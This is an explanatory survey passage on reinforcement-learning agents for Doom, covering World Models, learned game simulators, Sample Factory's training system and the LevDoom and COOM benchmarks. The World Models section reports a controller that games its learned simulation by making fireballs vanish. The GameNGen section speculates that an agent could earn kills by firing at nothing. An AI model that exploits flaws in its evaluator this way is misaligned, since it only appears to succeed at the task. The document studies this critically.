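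*Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), a thesis with a chapter on Arnold, argues that mapping and planning become extremely hard to learn through reward alone as environments grow larger and more realistic. So its later systems for longer journeys keep separate learned modules but add an explicit map. One of them learned to explore buildings with less than a seventy-fifth of the experience that earlier methods needed.

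## World Models: learning to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulation

IntelAct's network predicted three numbers a few seconds ahead, whereas the networks in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) predicted the whole next image of the game and whether the player would be dead in it. These predictions replaced the game during training, so the agent learned Take Cover, the scenario in which it sidesteps fireballs, without practising in Doom. It then survived for an average of 31 seconds in the real game, compared with six for an agent that moved at random.

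### Compressor, predictor and controller

The first of the agent's three parts is an image compressor, a network called a variational autoencoder. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each consists of 12,288 numbers. The compressor reduces these to a code of 64 numbers, z, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training makes the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original and gives similar pictures similar codes. The compressor has 4.4 million adjustable weights.

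The second part is a predictor with 1.7 million weights. It is a recurrent network of the LSTM type, which Arnold also used. From the current code, the agent's action aₜ and its own memory hₜ, it estimates

P(zₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

where d is 1 if the agent dies and 0 if it does not. For the next code, the predictor gives a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and width. A single best guess would work badly because a monster either fires or holds its fire, and the average of those two futures is half a fireball, which never occurs in Doom. To produce the next frame, the program picks one of the five curves at random, according to their weights, and draws a code from it.

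The controller, which chooses the actions, has only 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 numbers in the code and the 1,024 numbers from the predictor's memory. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The agent moves left if the result is in the lowest third of that range, stays put if it is in the middle third and moves right if it is in the highest.

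### Training without the game

The experiment ran as follows:

1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 episodes of the real Take Cover, while the program recorded its frames and actions.
2. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the compressor on these frames and converted the recordings into codes.
3. They trained the predictor on the sequences of codes, actions and deaths.
4. They then used the predictor as the game. It produced a code, the controller chose an action, and the predictor produced the next code. If the predicted probability of death rose above 50%, the episode ended.
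5. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES searched for controller weights that survived as long as possible in this simulation.
6. Ha and Schmidhuber tested the finished controller in ViZDoom. The compressor now encoded real frames, and the predictor kept running only to supply its memory.

In each round, CMA-ES tests 64 sets of weights for 16 episodes each, then moves its search towards the sets that scored best. It needs only the length of each episode and does not need to identify which sidestep saved the agent. During this search, the simulation runs entirely on codes, without drawing any pictures.

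### Temperature and the two scores

Ha and Schmidhuber could change how random the simulation was through a setting called temperature, τ. Ellefsen, Martin and Torresen (2019), in *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?*, explain that temperature can affect both the choice between the bell curves and the width of each curve. In its usual form, it changes the probability of choosing curve k from its original weight πₖ to

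πₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ πⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one curve stands for "no new fireball" and has a weight of 0.9, while another stands for "a monster fires" and has a weight of 0.1. At τ = 1, a monster fires in 10% of draws. This rises to about 13% at τ = 1.15, and falls to 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and roughly one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 episodes of the real game. The scores are tics survived, with standard deviations, and an episode lasts at most 2,100 tics:

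| Temperature in training | Score in the simulation | Score in ViZDoom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The scenario counted as solved at an average score above 750. The controller trained at 1.15 passed easily, while the one trained at 1.30 only just passed but scored much more consistently across episodes. A later version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), gives the same scores.

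At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived nearly the whole minute in the simulation but less than six seconds in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the result at a temperature of 0.1 as worse than random movement. The gap is only 17 tics, or half a second, which could be luck, so the safer conclusion is that these controllers were no better than random.

The best temperature is also uncertain. The difference between 868 and 1,092 is about three times its standard error, so the controller that scored 1,092 was probably better. But each row appears to describe a single trained controller, and another round of training might have produced the highest score at a temperature of 1.00.

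### Fireballs that go out

In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller learned to cheat in ways that would not work in Doom itself. In some episodes, it moved so that the simulated monsters never fired. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear.

The predictor was trained on recordings of random movement, so its predictions could be badly wrong after a sequence of moves unlike any in those recordings. Evolution selects the controller weights that keep the agent alive longest, whether by dodging fireballs or by causing prediction errors. Such errors were easier for the controller to exploit because 1,024 of its 1,088 inputs came from the predictor's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player read the internal state of the game engine.

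At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so it did not need to find movements that stopped them. At any moment, the most likely future is one without a new fireball, and the predictor almost always produced the most likely future. Nearly any controller would then get close to the maximum score, so evolution would not favor one that dodges.

Ellefsen and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They trained five predictors of the same design on Take Cover and generated ten sequences of 1,000 steps from each. Fireballs tended strongly to appear when one particular bell curve had the highest weight, so a low temperature could plausibly prevent them from appearing. The evidence is indirect because they didn't vary the temperature or train controllers.

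More randomness makes the monsters fire. It also spoils tricks that depend on the predictor responding identically each time, while dodging a fireball still works if the fireball wobbles. With too much randomness, the agent sometimes dies whatever it does, and the controller learns less from each episode. Randomness made cheating harder, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not claim that it ruled it out.

The most important result in the table is that the simulated scores did not show which controllers would fail in ViZDoom. The two controllers that scored highest in the simulation scored lowest in the real game. Someone choosing a temperature from the simulated scores alone would have chosen 0.1. The controller trained entirely inside the simulation, but finding the right temperature required tests in the real game, and 1,092 is the best score from five such tests.

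*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game." Researchers have tried other safeguards since *World Models*. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), several predictors estimate rewards and when episodes end, and the agent trains on the average of their estimates. Simulated episodes also vary randomly in length so that the agent cannot exploit a fixed ending.

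### One room, two directions

Take Cover is an unusually easy game to simulate. The agent can only move left or right, so it always faces the same wall of monsters, and the predictor does not have to keep track of rooms that are out of view. The game also has no ammunition or doors to simulate. Even random movement produces plenty of fireballs for the training data. In My Way Home, by contrast, a random agent would seldom reach the vest, so its recordings would contain little information about the route.

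For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the procedure in a loop in which the improved agent plays the real game, its new recordings improve the predictor, and the agent trains again. They also suggested rewarding the agent for reaching situations the predictor gets wrong. They did not test either idea in Doom.

The simulation was inaccurate even in this one room. It reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls but failed to track the number of monsters. The controller still learned to dodge fireballs, which shows that a simulation can be useful without being exact, at least when the errors don't affect the skill being learned.

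The experiment also doesn't show whether the simulation saved any effort, because Ha and Schmidhuber never trained an agent in the real Take Cover for comparison. They argue that their simulation takes less computation to run since it skips the graphics, but ViZDoom is also very fast, and they give no timings for either.

### GameNGen, a playable Doom without an engine

Six years later, *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) presented a far more convincing imitation of Doom. Its system, GameNGen, uses a neural network to generate every frame, and a person can play it at 20 frames per second on a single Google AI chip.

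The researchers first trained an agent in ViZDoom for 50 million steps. Its rewards included 1,000 points for a kill, 500 for finding a secret and extra points for reaching new areas, because the aim was varied play rather than a high score. They recorded the agent throughout its training, including its first random moves, and used 70 million of the resulting frames.

Valevski and colleagues then adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, to produce the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions. In play, the network works from its own earlier frames, so small errors soon build up. They added noise to the earlier frames during training, which taught the network to correct flawed input. Without this step, the picture broke down after 10 to 20 frames.

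When GameNGen predicted a single frame from a history of real gameplay, the frame had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.4 decibels, similar to a heavily compressed JPEG. This is a typical error of about 9 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. The frame scored 0.249 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference in which 0 means identical. When GameNGen generates longer sequences, they diverge from the real game within a few frames, mainly because the player moves at a slightly different speed.

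Valevski and colleagues also showed ten people short clips of the real game and the simulation side by side. The raters picked out the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips (guessing would give 50%). With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of generated play, they were right 50% of the time. The researchers could often tell the two apart after a few seconds of play.

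These results show that GameNGen's pictures look right, but not that they follow Doom's rules. The longest clips were about as long as GameNGen's memory, just over three seconds, so the raters had little chance to notice a room changing while the player looked away. Valevski and colleagues report that if the player keeps shooting, GameNGen may create an enemy, because the recorded agent usually shot when enemies were present. An agent trained in GameNGen to collect kills could presumably exploit this by firing at nothing.

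The quality of the simulation also depends on the play used to train it. GameNGen was trained on recordings of an agent. When it was tested on recordings of human play, a single predicted frame had a PSNR of 25.1. After three seconds of generated play, the PSNR was 19.0, compared with 16.8 for a version trained on random movement. GameNGen makes mistakes in some places the agent never explored. Valevski and colleagues did not train or test an agent inside the simulation.

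### Doom agents in later simulators

*EDELINE* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a learned simulator to train agents on five ViZDoom scenarios, including Deadly Corridor and Predict Position. Its method repeats a cycle much like the one Ha and Schmidhuber proposed. The agent plays the real game, the new recordings improve the simulator, and the agent then practises in simulated sequences that start from real frames. Each sequence lasts only 15 decisions, or 1.7 seconds of play, which gives errors little time to build up.

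Lee and colleagues report better results in Deadly Corridor and Predict Position than with DIAMOND, an earlier simulator with a memory of only four frames. They changed the scenarios' rewards, for example by giving a point for each medical kit in Health Gathering, so their scores should not be compared with results under the standard rules.

According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the reason for such cycles is that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the agent reaches only after its policy changes. The survey's example of an agent trained inside a video simulator is Dreamer 4, which plays Minecraft.

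Two Doom simulators from 2026 use agents only to produce recordings. For *MultiGen*, Po, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded over 10 million frames of an existing agent exploring 100 generated maps. Their simulator stores the map and the player's position separately from the picture, so people can edit the level and two players can share it. They measured how closely its frames matched the real game. Between frames 128 and 256 of a sequence, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher is better) was 18.6, compared with 17.3 for GameNGen's method.

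In *FANE*, Zhao, Wu and Xia (2026) came closer to measuring what an agent could exploit. They replayed recorded actions for 30 seconds and counted rule violations, such as ammunition falling without a shot or dead enemies coming back. On unfamiliar maps, simulators that kept no separate record of the game's state broke the rules 24 to 43 times per minute. FANE, which tracks health, ammunition and positions in a second network, broke them about twice per minute. But it generates only 0.35 frames per second, so 30 seconds of play take 25 minutes. Generating a million frames of practice for an agent would take 33 days on one graphics card.

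## Sample Factory: billions of frames and self-play

Sample Factory, a training system from Intel Labs and the University of Southern California, processes a million frames of the real Doom in about seven seconds on one machine. Petrenko and colleagues built it in 2020 because recent progress in reinforcement learning had come mostly from larger experiments, which usually ran on hundreds of computers. Vladlen Koltun, one of its developers, had also co-developed IntelAct.

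### Three jobs that don't wait for each other

Training involves three kinds of computation: running the game, running the network to choose actions, and adjusting the network's weights. In a simple training program they take turns, so the games stand still while the network chooses and again while it learns. Sample Factory gives each job to separate processes:

- Rollout workers only run the games. Each logical processor core has one worker, which looks after many copies of Doom.
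- Policy workers collect the latest images from many games, run the network on the graphics card, and send back the actions.
- The learner takes finished stretches of 32 decisions and uses them to update the weights.

The processes exchange data through shared memory. A worker writes an image there and sends only its address, because repackaging more than a gigabyte per second would slow the system down.

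A rollout worker would still have to wait for its actions, so it splits its games into two groups. It advances one group while a policy worker chooses actions for the other. With k games per worker, the wait practically disappears if

k/2 > t_action / t_game

where t_action is the time it takes to get an action and t_game the time it takes to advance one game by a step. If these were 4 and 0.5 milliseconds, each group would need more than eight games.

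### Learning from slightly outdated play

Because the games never stop, the learner often receives experience from a version of the policy that it has since changed. This is called policy lag. If n workers each run k games for T decisions, and the learner takes N decisions per update, the oldest decisions in a stretch are on average

nkT / N − 1

updates out of date. With 20 workers, 16 games each, 32 decisions and batches of 2,048, that is 10,240 / 2,048 − 1 = 4 updates. In the ViZDoom experiments, the average lag was 5 to 10 updates.

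Sample Factory keeps the lag down by giving policy workers the new weights at once, even in the middle of a game. It then makes two corrections, both based on the ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

Here μ is the old policy that chose action a, and π is the current one.

The first correction comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much one piece of experience can change the policy. Sample Factory's limits for ρ are 1/1.1 and 1.1. If the old policy fired with a probability of 0.20 and the shot turned out better than the critic expected, the learner makes firing more likely. Once the probability passes 0.22, which is 1.1 times the old value, that shot no longer raises it.

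The second correction, V-trace, adjusts the return that the critic learns to predict. With Sample Factory's settings, the target for a situation s₀ is

V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ c₀c₁⋯cₜ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)], where cₜ = min(1, ρₜ)

The bracket measures how much better or worse each step went than the critic predicted. If an action had a probability of 0.4 under the old policy and has a probability of 0.1 under the current one, that step and all later steps count a quarter as much. The cap at 1 stops an action that has become much more likely from dominating the target.

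### Frames per second

Petrenko and colleagues compared Sample Factory with four other training systems, using the same network in each. The machine had 36 processor cores and one graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. The ViZDoom test used a simplified version of Battle, the maze from IntelAct's experiments, with images of 128 by 72 pixels. The table gives the highest speeds in frames per second. Its last row is the limit with random actions and no learning.

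| Training system | ViZDoom | Share of limit | DeepMind Lab | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample Factory | 146,551 | 45.4% | 42,149 | 84.8% |
| rlpyt | 73,544 | 22.8% | 32,948 | 66.3% |
| SeedRL | 34,428 | 10.7% | 34,773 | 70.0% |
| IMPALA (RLlib version) | 12,391 | 3.8% | 13,932 | 28.0% |
| IMPALA (DeepMind version) | 10,708 | 3.3% | 8,782 | 17.7% |
| Games alone | 322,907 | 100% | 49,679 | 100% |

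A frame in these figures is one tic of the game, whether or not the agent saw it. Each decision lasts four tics, so 146,551 frames per second is about 36,600 decisions per second, and each second of training covers 70 minutes of normal play. A desktop computer with ten cores and an older graphics card reached 59,525 frames per second.

In DeepMind Lab, Sample Factory ran at close to the speed of the games. Doom runs so fast that the graphics card became the bottleneck, because the processor produced frames faster than the card could process them for training.

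Speed is useful only if the agent learns as much from each frame. On two standard ViZDoom scenarios, agents trained with Sample Factory and SeedRL learned about equally well per frame, and Sample Factory took a quarter of the time. The comparison with rlpyt is less direct because rlpyt's learner waits for every game to finish its stretch of frames, so running more games also changes the batch size and therefore the learning.

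Newer simulators also run the game itself on the graphics card. *JAXenstein* (2026) reports about six times as many steps per second as ViZDoom, partly because it draws small images directly instead of shrinking larger ones. However, its training comparison ran ViZDoom with Stable Baselines3, a general-purpose library, so it does not show how much faster JAXenstein is than ViZDoom with Sample Factory.

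### The standard scenarios and the battle mazes

Petrenko and colleagues' agents matched or exceeded earlier published results on most of the standard scenarios they tried, with ten training runs per scenario. After that, scores could do little to distinguish strong agents on scenarios with a fixed maximum score, such as Basic and Health Gathering. When several methods come close to the maximum, they differ mainly in how quickly they reach it, and the comparison with SeedRL used standard scenarios to compare that speed.

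The ceiling matters less for agents with little or no practice in Doom. In *Player-1*'s 2026 tests, general game agents averaged 14% to 90% of the maximum on the two Health Gathering maps. Lightly trained specialists also fall well short of the maximum. Sun and Zhang trained two older types of agent on Health Gathering Supreme for four million iterations. The best average survival times were 2,086 steps for plain deep Q-learning and 2,563 for the version with memory, out of a possible 4,201 in their setup.

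Battle and Battle 2 leave more room for improvement because the agent can always kill more monsters. Over four runs, Petrenko and colleagues report scores well above those of IntelAct's method on both. On Battle, their agents also beat a version of that method that received depth and object outlines from a separate vision system. Their agents received the picture and numbers a player can see on screen. The researchers left out the previous reward, a common extra input, because it can reveal hidden data such as the damage an agent has dealt.

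The 2020 paper gives the battle results as curves. For a later agent, trained with Sample Factory 2.0, the model card *sample factory 2 doom battle* lists an average reward of 56.2 ± 6.7 on Battle. IntelAct's method scored 33.5 frags. The two numbers may not measure quite the same thing, since the 2020 agents also earned small rewards for picking up health and ammunition. Much of the improvement may come from more training, because IntelAct's method trained on only 200 million frames, which Sample Factory can process in 23 minutes.

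### Populations of agents against bots

For a harder test, Petrenko and colleagues made two new environments, Duel and Deathmatch, from large maps popular for competitive matches. The opponents were Doom's built-in bots.

The agents had nearly all of a human player's controls, including doors, lifts and weapon choice. They could also turn by up to 12.5 degrees per decision, in steps of 1.25. Altogether there were

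3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 21 = 12,096

possible actions. The network did not have to score each one. It made seven separate choices, such as forward, backward or neither, which took only 41 outputs. Each decision lasted two tics instead of the usual four, because finer control improved the agents' aim and movement.

The researchers trained eight agents at a time with population-based training, which adjusts the training settings while the agents learn. Every five million frames, it ranked the agents and did two things:

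1. It randomly changed some settings of the bottom 70%, raising or lowering each chosen one by a factor of 1.2. The settings included the learning rate and the sizes of the shaping rewards.
2. It replaced the networks of the worst 30% with copies from the best 30%.

A shaping reward that helps agents win therefore tends to spread through the population, and nobody has to tune its size by hand. The ranking uses a separate goal, which was the number of kills in this experiment.

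The final agents won every match against the bots at the highest difficulty. In four-minute matches, they averaged 80.5 frags to the bots' 12.6 in Deathmatch and 34.7 to 3.6 in Duel. A later Duel agent, published as *doom duel bots pbt*, has an average reward of 38.2.

### Self-play duels

In the next experiment, eight agents learned Duel by playing one another. Multiplayer games ran up to two or three times slower than single-player ones because the players' copies of Doom had to exchange data at every step.

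An agent now received a better agent's network only if its own win rate was far lower, which kept the population more varied. Agents were also now ranked by wins alone. Petrenko and colleagues had not ranked them this way against the bots because the agents soon won every match, which made wins useless for comparing them.

Each agent trained for 2.5 billion frames, making 20 billion for the population. At 35 frames per second, that is the 18 years of play that Petrenko and colleagues report. Each agent played about 2.3 years of game time, compared with 66 days for IntelAct's method on the battle mazes. The machine had 36 cores and four graphics cards. A follow-up study measured 67,000 frames per second for duels on similar hardware, and at that speed the 20 billion frames would take about three and a half days.

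Petrenko and colleagues then had the best self-play agent play 100 matches against the best agent trained against bots. The self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and tied 19. Both had trained for the same number of frames, so extra practice does not explain the result. Petrenko and colleagues concluded that the bot-trained agent had overfitted to a single type of opponent. The comparison used only one agent from each population, but the margin is far too large to be luck in the individual games.

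This result also makes a perfect record against bots weaker evidence of how an agent would do against people. The losing agent came from a population that beat the hardest bots every time, yet it hardly won a match against an opponent with different habits. A person can change tactics on purpose, for example by waiting behind a door for an agent that always takes the same route. Petrenko and colleagues note that learned agents had already beaten people in 3D games, but only in limited scenarios.

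Self-play scores have the opposite weakness, because the opponents improve along with the agent. One self-play duel model, which andrewzhang505 shared as *doom duel selfplay*, has an average reward of 0.40 ± 0.49. Those figures fit an agent that gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise and wins 40% of its matches, but two beginners could produce the same score as two experts.

### Agents that can hear

In *Agents that Listen*, Hegde, Kanervisto and Petrenko (2021) gave an agent stereo sound from the game, an advantage human players have in a duel. They modified ViZDoom to produce sound faster than real time and used Sample Factory to train populations of four agents for two billion steps. In 100 matches against an agent without sound, the agent with sound won 53, lost 31 and drew 16.

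The hearing agent won 22 more of the 84 decided matches than its opponent, whereas the gap between two equally good agents would typically be about √84 ≈ 9. It was therefore probably better, though luck in training could also explain its advantage. When Hegde and colleagues turned off the sound for one copy of the hearing agent, the normal copy won 74 to 17. That shows how much the agent relied on sound, but it exaggerates the value of hearing, since the silenced copy had never learned to play without it.

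The hearing agent located opponents by their gunfire and used loud weapons less often, perhaps to hide its own position. Hegde and colleagues did not test it against people.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

No newer agent seems to have played Sample Factory's 2020 agents or repeated their Duel and Deathmatch tests. Sun and Zhang's 2025 agent, Gunner, comes closest to a similar result with less training. It averaged 312 frags in 15-minute matches, or 20.8 per minute, compared with 20.1 for Sample Factory's Deathmatch agents. Gunner trained for eight million iterations, which is roughly 30 million frames if an iteration is one decision, or about 1% of what each Sample Factory agent used.

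But Gunner played on a different map, with a rocket launcher and eight enemies. Frags per minute depend heavily on how quickly an agent meets its next target, so the similar rates don't show similar skill. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, Sun and Zhang's original manuscript stated that the agent "far exceeds human players", and they toned down the claim after criticism in peer review.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a Doom player written as ordinary rules instead of a trained neural network. Jiayi Weng, who maintains EnvPool, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write it. Codex ran the program, watched recordings of its failures and edited the code. The resulting player finds monsters and supplies by colour, fights any monsters it sees, looks for supplies when it runs low, and otherwise explores. On EnvPool's version of Battle, it averaged 557 points over ten episodes,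 with a lowest score of 440.

The score of 557, about ten times Sample Factory's 56.2, cannot be a count of kills if the episodes had EnvPool's default length of one minute, because that would be nine kills per second. EnvPool lets users set rewards for hits, damage, health and ammunition as well as kills, according to its documentation page *ViZDoom*. The rule-based player also received counts of its hits and damage, the kind of hidden information that Petrenko and colleagues had kept from their agents.

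Another way to reduce the experience an agent needs is to start from human play. *Training a Tiny Doom Defender* takes a network of 1.3 million weights that had learned Defend the Center from 31,000 human examples, changes its design and continues training it with PPO. The paper reports that the agent played better afterwards, but the ammunition in this scenario limits how much an agent can improve.

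## LevDoom and COOM: altered levels and sequences of tasks

An agent trained and tested on one fixed map can score well by learning what that map looks like. IntelAct's agent lost almost 90% of its frags when the wall textures in its maze were changed, and some competition agents fired at walls they had not seen in training. Tristan Tomilin of Eindhoven University of Technology and several co-authors built two test suites in response to this weakness. LevDoom tests agents on altered versions of familiar scenarios. COOM trains an agent on one task after another and measures how much it remembers of the earlier ones.

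### How small a change can matter

Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues, in *Assessing the Robustness of Deep Q-Network Agents* (2021), took an agent that had learned Basic, the room with one stationary monster, and changed the appearance of individual objects. The rules and the monster's behaviour stayed the same. Each score below is an average over 200 episodes, and a score of about 70 or more means that the agent reliably kills the monster:

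| What changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.9 |
| Everything in plain colours, with a blue rectangle as the monster | 72.7 |
| Different monster picture | 29.5 |
| Animated walls | 57.3 |
| Animated ceiling | −88.5 |
| Animated floor | −152.0 |
| Animated walls, ceiling and floor | −140.8 |

With animated surfaces, the agent fired constantly, wherever the monster stood, and killed it only by chance. Another agent, trained in the plain-coloured room, stood still when it met Doom's usual monster, whatever the walls, floor and ceiling looked like. The networks received small greyscale images, so the agents were reacting to patterns of light and dark, not to hue.

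The drop was sometimes abrupt. When Serafim and colleagues blended the normal and animated rooms, the first agent scored 73.2 with an even mix and −133.3 when the animated room made up three quarters of the picture. They trained only one agent per room, so another training run might give different numbers, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 200 points.

Varied training helps agents handle unfamiliar conditions. Serafim and colleagues cite an earlier ViZDoom study in which new textures on the same map no longer affected agents trained with many random ones. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that, in some games, training on automatically generated levels let agents play new levels of the same kind.

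### LevDoom's difficulty levels

LevDoom has four scenarios, each with five levels of difficulty. The score is survival time in Defend the Center, Health Gathering and Dodge Projectiles, which resembles Take Cover. In Seek and Slay, where the agent hunts monsters, the score is the number of kills. The standard Defend the Center rewards kills, so its scores are not comparable with LevDoom's.

The project's code page, *LevDoom*, lists seven kinds of change: textures, obstacles, the height of the agent's viewpoint, the speed of enemies, and the size, type and drawing style of enemies and items. The level depends on how many changes apply at once. *DoomSuite*, a related collection of environments, lists these versions of Defend the Center:

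| Level | Changes at once | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The default room |
| 1 | One | Fast enemies; flying enemies; fuzzy enemies; resized enemies; gore; mossy bricks; stone walls |
| 2 | Two | Gore and mossy bricks; resized fuzzy enemies; stone walls and flying enemies |
| 3 | Three | Fast resized enemies and gore; fuzzy enemies, gore and stone walls; resized flying enemies and mossy bricks |
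| 4 | All combined | One version |

The developers tested three algorithms: deep Q-learning, PPO and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to deep Q-learning. According to the project's *Reinforcement Learning Module*, each agent trained on all the versions in levels 0 and 1, then played levels 2 to 4 without further training. The developers repeated this with five random seeds. *LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports that the algorithms "fail to prevail in modified environments" and that the higher levels were harder.

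In Defend the Center, every change in levels 2 and 3 also appears alone in level 1. An agent trained only up to level 1 has therefore seen stone walls and flying enemies, but never together. Its score on levels 2 and 3 measures how well it handles new combinations of familiar changes, which should be easier than handling a monster it has never seen.

Defining difficulty by the number of changes is convenient, but an individual agent may not do worse with each added change. Serafim and colleagues' agent did slightly worse with an animated floor alone than with three animated surfaces. According to *DoomSuite*, most of the changes would not make the game harder for people, although new enemy types and obstacles might affect gameplay. Faster enemies presumably make it harder for anyone. When enemies are faster, a lower score could mean that the agent no longer recognises them, or only that they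 reach it sooner. Training a second agent directly on the altered version would help distinguish these explanations.

LevDoom tests how well an agent performs a learned task when its surroundings change. Within each scenario, the goal and controls stay the same, and the agent cannot adapt during the test.

### COOM's sequences

For *COOM* (2023), Tomilin, Fang and colleagues turned to continual learning, in which an agent learns several tasks in turn and should still be able to do the earlier ones. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means that training on a new task overwrites what they learned before. COOM has eight scenarios, which the agent meets in this order:

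| Scenario | What the agent has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pitfall | Run down a corridor without falling into pits | Distance |
| Arms Dealer | Pick up weapons and deliver them to a platform | Deliveries |
| Hide and Seek | Keep away from monsters that attack at close range | Survival time |
| Floor is Lava | Reach safe platforms that keep changing place | Survival time |
| Chainsaw | Find stationary monsters and saw them in half | Kills |
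| Raise the Roof | Press switches to stop a ceiling from coming down | Survival time |
| Run and Gun | Find and shoot stationary monsters | Kills |
| Health Gathering | Collect medical kits | Survival time |

Some goals in the CO8 ("cross-objective") sequence conflict, since the agent has to run from monsters in Hide and Seek but walk right up to them in Chainsaw. The action button also changes function between tasks, making the agent sprint in one, shoot in another and press a switch in a third.

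The "cross-domain" sequence, CD8, consists of eight versions of Run and Gun with LevDoom-style changes to textures, monsters, obstacles and viewpoint. CO4 and CD4 contain the last four tasks of CO8 and CD8, while CO16 and CD16 go through all eight twice. A seventh sequence, COC, has a harder version of every task in CO8. In Raise the Roof, for example, the switches blend into the wall.

The agent trains for 200,000 steps on each task. Every 1,000 steps, it plays ten test episodes of every task in the sequence, including those it has not reached yet.

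### Three measures and a worked example

Kills and survival times have different units, so Tomilin and colleagues convert each score to a success value, s. A random agent's score becomes 0, and the score of an agent trained on that task alone until it stops improving becomes 1. The trained agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that also encourages varied actions. Because a success of 1 reflects only this algorithm's performance, it may be well below the best possible play.

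For n tasks and T training steps in total, average performance is

P = (1 / nT) Σᵢ Σₜ sᵢ(t)

where sᵢ(t) is the success on task i at step t. Forgetting is the average drop between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence:

F = 1/(n − 1) Σᵢ [sᵢ(end of task i) − sᵢ(end of sequence)]

The sum leaves out the last task, which the agent has had no time to forget. Forward transfer compares how quickly the agent learns a task with how quickly a fresh SAC agent learns it:

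FT = 1/(n − 1) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / (1 − Bᵢ)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the average success of the agent and the fresh agent, respectively, while training on task i. This sum leaves out the first task. Dividing by 1 − Bᵢ expresses the gain as a share of the possible improvement.

Suppose an agent learns three tasks, with these invented results:

| Task | Average success in stages 1, 2 and 3 | End of own training | End of sequence | Fresh agent's average |
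|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | – |
| Second | 0, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The nine stage averages add up to 3.8, so P = 3.8/9 ≈ 0.42. Forgetting is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. Earlier practice helped with the second task, where the transfer is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, and hindered the third, where it is (0.5 − 0.6)/0.4 = −0.25. The average forward transfer is 0.075, so it can be near zero even when one task shows a large gain and another a large loss.

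The formula for P also counts tasks before the agent has trained on them. An agent that mastered each of eight tasks instantly and forgot nothing would score only 36/64 ≈ 0.56 if it had no success on tasks before training on them. Tomilin and colleagues observed no notable early success in CO8, yet they report averages of up to 0.89. They must have calculated the published figures differently, perhaps as averages at the end of the sequence, which would be 0.7 in the example.

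### Which methods remembered

Tomilin and colleagues combined SAC with several continual-learning methods and ran each with ten random seeds. Fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, continues training without protecting earlier skills.

| Method | How it protects earlier skills | Performance, CD8 | Performance, CO8 | Forgetting, CO8 | Forward transfer, CO8 | Performance, COC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
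| ClonEx-SAC | Imitates saved examples of its own earlier play | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| PackNet | Freezes the weights that matter most for each task | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| L2 | Penalises all changes to weights | 0.87 | 0.71 | −0.04 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.38 | 0.07 |
| MAS | The same, with a different measure of importance | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
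| Fine-tuning | No protection | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| VCL | Keeps the range of plausible weights close to the old one | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| A-GEM | Adjusts updates that conflict with saved examples | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

ClonEx-SAC and PackNet kept nearly all their earlier skills and still learned new ones. The results don't show which is better, because their confidence intervals on CO8 overlap and their averages over five sequences are 0.73 and 0.74.

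L2 and EWC also forgot almost nothing, but they learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh agent. Their penalties seem to have kept the network too close to its old weights. When Tomilin and colleagues weakened the penalties, the agents forgot more without learning noticeably better.

Fine-tuning had nearly as much forward transfer as the two leading methods, although its success on earlier tasks fell by about half. An agent can evidently use an old skill to learn a new task and then lose that skill. Tomilin and colleagues think that most of the transfer comes from navigation, because an agent that keeps walking into walls does badly at almost every task.

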